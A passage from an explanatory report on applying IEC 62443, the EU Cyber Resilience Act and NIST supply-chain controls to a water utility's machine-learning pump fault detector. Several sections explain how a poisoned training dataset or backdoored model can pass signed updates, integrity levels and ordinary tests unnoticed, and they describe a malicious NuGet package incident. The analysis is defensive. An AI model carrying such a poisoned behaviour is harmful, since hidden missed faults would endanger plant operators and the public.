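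7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

plants for a year. Even then, certification might not be the cause, because companies that pay for it probably also spend more on security staff and newer equipment. A comparison of the same plants before and after certification would avoid some of this problem, although the attackers would be changing in the meantime.

The European draft of part 4-2 may at least make certificates easier to compare. It adds acceptance criteria for each requirement and a full evaluation method, so different assessors are more likely to reach the same verdict on the same product.

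### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design, update and maintain digital products securely. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

The duty to report security problems began earlier, on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. After learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month. A manufacturer that doesn't know which libraries its products contain will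 struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline when the flaw is in one of those libraries.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised" standards. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025) describes these standards as voluntary. However, once the EU lists one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers.

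It is uncertain whether any part of IEC 62443 will reach that list. CENELEC wrote its amendment to 4-2 so that the EU could cite it under the Act, with the amended 4-1 as a supporting document. Public comment on the 4-2 draft closed in June 2026, and the catalogue entry for CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) gives August 2027 as the publication date. That would leave manufacturers about four months before the Act applies in full. But IBF Solutions, a private compliance company, considers it unlikely that the EU will list 4-1, 4-2 or 3-3, with or without the amendments. Its article, *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* (16 November 2026), relies on statements from the standards bodies' webinars. The forecast is not an official decision, but it deserves some weight because it is more recent than the drafts.

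IEC 62443 may instead gain legal force indirectly. DKE's *CRA-Normungsprojekte* (2026), a status list from the German electrotechnical standards body, includes seven planned standards in the EN 50770 series, all based on IEC 62443. They cover network and security products for industrial use, such as firewalls, routers and VPN software. IBF reports that all seven will use the risk analysis method from part 4-1. None covers pump controllers, so their manufacturers would need another way to show compliance.

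The wider programme is behind schedule. On 10 November 2026, the European Commission approved a longer deadline for the product-specific standards, which is now the end of January 2027 instead of the end of October 2026. The first standard written for the Act, which sets out general principles for all kinds of digital products, appeared on 18 November, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. IBF reports that the EU has no plans to list the first standard in the Official Journal either. As of early December 2026, an IEC 62443 certificate can therefore help a manufacturer show good practice, but it does not create a legal presumption that the product complies.

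CCI argues that industrial companies cannot comply with the Act unless the EU adapts it to their long product lifetimes and limited opportunities for patching. Standards based on IEC 62443 would meet part of this objection, since the series already accepts compensating countermeasures. However, BSI, the British standards body, states that the amendment to 4-1 is regional and that the committee will not offer it to the IEC. Manufacturers that sell worldwide may therefore have to follow two versions of the same standard unless the committees reconcile the European text with the IEC's second edition.

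## Applying IEC 62443 to machine learning in industrial plants

IEC 62443 has no part on machine learning, so the water utility has to work out for itself how the standards apply to its pump detector. *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026), a set of slides by the secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, states that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current security and safety standards. The slides give the secretary's own opinions, not the committee's.

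### Standards, positions and opinions

Thermos (2026), a consultant, makes the most direct proposal for extending IEC 62443. *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* argues that data pipelines, model stores and inference services (programs that run a trained model on new data) belong to the control system's security architecture once they influence operational decisions. This is sensible, because a poisoned detector could let a pump fail without anyone touching a controller. But it is hard to say where the architecture would end, because the volunteers who maintain the vendor's 60 packages also influence the detector, and the utility cannot impose requirements on them.

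ISA is more cautious in its own November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*. ISA names data poisoning and open-source AI systems as concerns, and concedes that AI has "no well-established assurance regime and a lack of clear standards". The paper sets no technical requirements and mentions IEC 62443 only near the end, as a framework for dealing with vulnerabilities in control systems.

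ISA's cybersecurity alliance, ISAGCA, makes a stronger claim in its summary of the paper, *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*, which presents the series as a comprehensive foundation for securing control systems that use AI. The summary also credits the paper with calling for controls on bias and model drift (loss of accuracy as conditions change), though the paper discusses neither. An ISAGCA guest post, *AI and Machine Learning in Automation*, has more practical advice: vet third-party models and libraries, separate AI systems from critical control networks, and keep earlier versions of a model to revert to. The alliance has guest posts reviewed but does not treat them as ISA's views.

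Experts disagree about how much the existing standards cover. In May 2026 Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told the trade magazine Food Engineering that companies following IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI". The same month, Belliardi listed reasons for doubt: some third-party libraries in AI systems are not fully vetted, incidents may be impossible to reproduce, and testing is at an early stage. Reynolds's view is reasonable when the threat is an intruder trying to reach the detector through the plant network, but much less convincing when the threat is false labels in a dataset the vendor downloaded.

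New standards for securing AI in industrial plants are some way off. Belliardi's list of IEC 62443 parts under revision includes patch management, system requirements and product development, but none of the titles mentions AI. The committee also has a temporary group on AI in industrial automation, with 22 members on its organisation chart compared with 185 in the group that writes IEC 62443. The larger group does most of its IEC 62443 work with ISA's own committee, ISA99, and Belliardi lists no separate ISA99 project on AI. Work on physical safety is further along, with three parts of ISO/IEC 22440, a joint standard on AI and functional safety, in preparation. Belliardi considers security standards for plants that rely heavily on AI more urgent.

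### Official guidance on AI in plants

Government agencies have gone into more detail in joint guidance on AI in operational technology, published on 3 December 2025 by the Australian Signals Directorate, the US agency CISA and seven others. The agencies observe that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, not plants. They do not mention IEC 62443, and they refer readers looking for technical standards on AI security to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, which has a document on data supply chains.

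The guidance is voluntary. It recommends that plant owners demand the following from suppliers:

| Request to the supplier | What the utility could ask the detector's vendor |
|---|---|
| Details of AI features in the contract | Which results come from the model, and which from fixed rules? |
| An SBOM and the model's supply chain | Which packages and pre-trained model does it contain, and where is the model hosted? |
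| Notice if the AI may give improper advice | Will the vendor tell us if it misses faults at another customer's plant? |
| A policy on the use of plant data | Where do our recordings go, and may the vendor train other customers' models on them? |
| Operation without a constant internet connection | Does the detector keep working if the vendor's cloud is down? |
| Operator control over AI features | Can our staff switch it off? |

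The third request is particularly useful, because an ordinary duty to report software vulnerabilities might not cover a model that has learned something false. But none of the requests explicitly covers where the training data came from. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also state that the minimum entries in an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software. A vendor could therefore supply a complete SBOM that omits the vibration dataset, so the utility should ask for the dataset by name.

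Later advice adds little on training data. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, covers plant security in general and aligns with IEC 62443. It suggests judging suppliers by their SBOMs and how they handle vulnerabilities, but warns that older plant products rarely have an SBOM.

NIST is planning a guide to AI in critical infrastructure. In an April concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) give examples of the systems they have in mind. One is a plant monitoring system that resists misleading inputs, with staff watching for conditions outside those in which it was verified. Another is a diagnostic assistant with an AI bill of materials. Sheh and Stanley also ask which existing guidance needs reinterpreting for AI, so NIST has not settled that question.

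### Zones and conduits for the detector

Suppose the detector runs on a server at the pumping station and the vendor trains it in a rented cloud. The utility could divide the system into four zones. The target levels are invented for this example and listed in the order of the seven foundational requirements: identification, use control, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability.

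| Zone | Contents | Target levels | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Wireless vibration sensors and their receiver | (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1) | False readings could hide a fault |
| Control | Pump controllers and operators' screens | (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3) | Wrong commands could damage pumps or cut off water |
| Inference | The server that runs the detector | (2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 1) | False results could hide a fault |
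| Training | The vendor's datasets, packages and stored models | (2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1) | A change here could affect every later version |

The inference zone needs only security level 1 for availability because the utility can manage without the detector for a day. The automatic pressure shutdown stays in its own zone, with no connection to the detector.

Five conduits carry the data:

- **Sensors to inference.** The receiver passes on vibration readings.
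- **Control to inference.** The controllers report pump speeds, which affect vibration. A data diode, a device that physically allows traffic in only one direction, stops the detector from sending anything back.
- **Inference to training.** The station sends new recordings to the vendor, who cannot log in to fetch them.
- **Training to inference.** The vendor supplies new versions of the detector. An engineer checks the signature and tests each version on a separate machine before installing it.
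- **Inference to maintenance staff.** The detector sends warnings to people, who decide what to do.

This layout follows the agencies' advice to push data out to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the plant. It also fits their use of the Purdue model, a common way of dividing plant networks into layers, in which they put predictive maintenance at the site-wide level, above the controllers.

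The detector could disturb the pumps without any attack, simply by sending too much data. In a fictional example about a generator, the agencies limit data collection to 80% of network capacity. If the utility has 40 sensors, each taking 20,000 two-byte readings a second, they produce

40 × 20,000 × 16 = 12.8 million bits per second

An older network with a capacity of 10 million bits per second could not carry the sensor data. The utility could give the sensors a separate network or send a ten-second recording every hour instead of a continuous stream.

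The training zone is the hardest to fit into IEC 62443 because the utility does not own it. The closest published text is the IEC's provisional part 1-6, which also covers cloud services. The utility could write its target levels for the vendor's cloud into the contract. It set the confidentiality target for that cloud at level 2 because, as the agencies warn, a model may retain plant measurements from its training data that would normally be short-lived.

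### What isolation contains

A poisoned dataset and a malicious package take similar routes through these zones, but the conduits block much more of the potential harm from the package than from the dataset.

| Boundary | Poisoned vibration dataset | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to training | Enters as recordings with false labels | Enters as code and may run immediately |
| Training to inference | Enters as altered weights in an approved update | Enters as code in the same update |
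| Inference to control | Sends nothing | The diode blocks any commands |
| Inference to the internet | Sends nothing | The firewall blocks every address except the vendor's |
| Inference to staff | No warning about a worn pump | Warnings altered or suppressed |

Isolation at the station does not protect the vendor's cloud, where the package could already have stolen the key that signs updates. It also does not stop the package from changing results inside the inference zone.

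The poisoned model can enter the network without a forbidden connection. The vendor made the update, so its signature is valid, and the engineer approved it. CISA cautions that separating networks "is not foolproof", since people can misconfigure them or allow too much traffic between them, but even a perfectly configured network would let this model in.

The definition of security in the draft of a new introductory part of IEC 62443 shows why the standards are hard to apply to this case. As Belliardi quotes it, the draft defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and "from unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". Nobody made an unauthorised change at the station. An attacker may have altered the dataset on somebody else's computer, perhaps years earlier, or the curators may have mislabelled the recordings by mistake, in which case the data may never have changed.

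### Datasets as outside components

Part 4-1's requirement on externally provided components (SM-9) fits the downloaded pre-trained model fairly well, because the product contains the model's weights, adjusted by further training. The requirement also fits the 60 packages, or at least those that the vendor ships with the detector.

The public dataset is a borderline third-party component. Its curators are independent of the vendor, which is part of how the draft European amendment defines such a component. But the vendor does not ship the recordings. They are closer to a tool used to build the product, which would bring them under SM-7, the requirement on the security of the development environment. SM-7 would help protect the vendor's copy from intruders but would not prompt anyone to check who labelled the recordings.

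SM-9 is the better fit because the dataset determines how the finished product behaves. An assessor could reasonably disagree, so the utility should state in the contract that SM-9 covers training datasets and pre-trained models as well as software.

### Retraining as a patch

Belliardi notes that a supplier may be unable to patch a single component of an AI system and have to retrain the model on new data instead. Retraining can change every weight in the model, whereas a software patch usually changes a small part of a program to correct a known fault.

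Part 4-1's rules on qualifying and documenting updates still make sense for a retrained model, but the vendor has to test much more. Suppose the old version classifies 95% of 1,000 test recordings correctly and the new one 96%. The new version is more accurate overall, but the 40 recordings it gets wrong may all come from one make of pump, and the old version may have classified all of them correctly.

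The vendor should therefore report results for each make separately. If a new version misses 10% of worn bearings of a certain make, a test on 30 such recordings will reveal at least one miss with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Like other tests on ordinary recordings, this would not find a backdoor.

CISA's process for changes in plants suits model retraining better than an ordinary patching routine does. Engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff review each change, and the plant makes a full backup before and after it. The utility can then restore the previous version, as the ISAGCA guest post recommends, but this helps only if that version is sound. If the vendor trained both versions on the same poisoned dataset, both may have the same fault.

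### Security levels and resistance to poisoning

IEC 62443's security levels describe an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. Someone who poisons a public dataset may need little money and no knowledge of pumps, which suggests level 2. Raising the detector's integrity level to 3 or 4 would not make it harder to poison. At those levels the detector has to check that its stored files are authentic and raise an alarm if somebody tries to change them, but a poisoned model would pass because its files are the ones the vendor signed.

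Resistance to poisoning needs a different measure. The voting method described earlier can guarantee that a given number of planted recordings would not reverse a particular result. The utility could ask for such a guarantee on, say, 90% of its test recordings. This would be a separate performance requirement alongside the target levels, because their scale of 1 to 4 does not measure how many planted recordings a result can withstand.

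Belliardi raises the broader problem that risk is hard to quantify because AI is probabilistic and can produce different outputs from the same input. This is serious for language models and agents, but less so for the pump detector, which would normally always give the same answer for the same recording.

### Advisory and control outputs

The detector only advises, so it might seem to need less protection than a program that runs the pumps. Thermos similarly argues that advice, supervisory influence and autonomous action require different levels of evidence.

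Human review works well against false alarms because a technician can inspect the pump and find nothing wrong. But when the detector classifies a worn pump as healthy, there is no warning to review. The agencies overlook missed faults in their generator example, where the only risk they list is that the owner might replace equipment too early. They also suggest monitoring for unusual values in the system's predictions, but a detector that misses faults in one make of pump may produce ordinary values.

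The danger depends on what else the utility does to find faults. If the detector catches a share *d* of failing pumps, and technicians with handheld meters independently catch a share *h*, the share that both miss is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector catches 90% of failing pumps (*d*) and the manual rounds catch 70% (*h*). Together they normally miss 3%. If a poisoned dataset makes the detector miss every fault in one make of pump, the share missed for that make rises to 30%. If the utility had stopped the manual rounds to save money, that share would rise from 10% to 100%. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI results against other sensors and warn that people may lose manual skills if they rely on AI too much.

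An advisory detector can therefore have a lower availability target than a controller, but its integrity target should stay high, especially if the utility has cut back on inspections.

If the detector could stop pumps by itself, a false result could cut off water. The utility would also have to replace the diode with a connection that carries commands, and a malicious package could use that connection too. The controllers would need to reject any command that might reduce pressure too far. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting how much AI controls equipment without human involvement, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation.

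### Incidents in plants

The closest documented supply-chain attack involved ordinary software rather than machine learning. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025), a report from the security company Socket, describes nine malicious packages on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. One, Sharp7Extend, imitated a library that programs use to communicate with Siemens S7 controllers. It contained the whole genuine library, plus code that could crash the program at random. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also made most attempts to write certain values to a controller fail without an error message.

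Pandya argues that the delay would help the package get through initial testing. That is true of the failed writes, but the crashes could begin immediately. Each use of the affected function had about a 20% chance of ending the program, so the chance of surviving ten uses was

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A test that used this function would probably have crashed, although a developer might have blamed the network.

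The nine packages had 9,488 downloads in total. Neither Socket nor Siemens names a plant that used Sharp7Extend. Siemens said the packages seemed to matter only for "yet unknown, non-Siemens software" and did not affect the integrity of the controllers' own software. Zones would have helped little if a plant had installed a program that used Sharp7Extend among its control equipment. Pandya recommends checking that each value has reached the controller, which would have exposed the failed writes.

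Attacks on water systems in 2026 exploited simpler weaknesses. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of US systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices were connected to the internet when they should not have been, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other equipment. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI as a tool to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers.

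Neither these reports nor the agencies' guidance on AI describes a poisoned dataset or model in a working plant. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, since plants often keep few logs and a bearing fault missed by a poisoned model looks like ordinary wear. Even so, a small utility should remove default passwords and disconnect exposed controllers before it spends much on defences against poisoning.

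### One purchase under both documents

For the detector, the two documents divide the work mainly between purchasing staff and engineers:

| Task | SP 800-161 | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to buy | Directors set limits on supplier risk, and purchasing staff assess the vendor (SR-6) | Engineers estimate what a wrong result could do at the station (part 3-2) |
| Writing the contract | Provenance, duties for subcontractors and notice of compromises (SR-4, SR-3(3), SR-8) | Target levels and a secure development process (parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2) |
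| Checking the public dataset | Origin, curators and hashes (SR-4, SR-6, SI-7) | Unclear, unless the contract applies SM-9 to data |
| Checking packages | Inventory and integrity (CM-8, SI-7) | The vendor's rules for outside components (SM-9) |
| Installing the detector | Inspection for tampering (SR-10) | Zones, conduits and secure installation work (parts 3-2 and 2-4) |
| Accepting a retrained model | Analysis of the change (CM-4) | Testing and documentation of the update (SUM-1, SUM-2) |

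Purchasing staff cannot decide how thoroughly to investigate the vendor until the engineers tell them the possible consequences of a wrong result. If purchasing staff then find that the vendor cannot say who labelled the dataset, the engineers have a reason to schedule more manual inspections. The utility can also avoid some duplicate work by accepting a certificate for part 4-1 as evidence in its supplier assessment, though the certificate may not cover training data.

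Neither document specifically requires anyone to test the detector on worn bearings from each make of pump. The utility should put that test in the contract, repeat it after every retraining, and name the engineer who can refuse the update if the detector fails the test.
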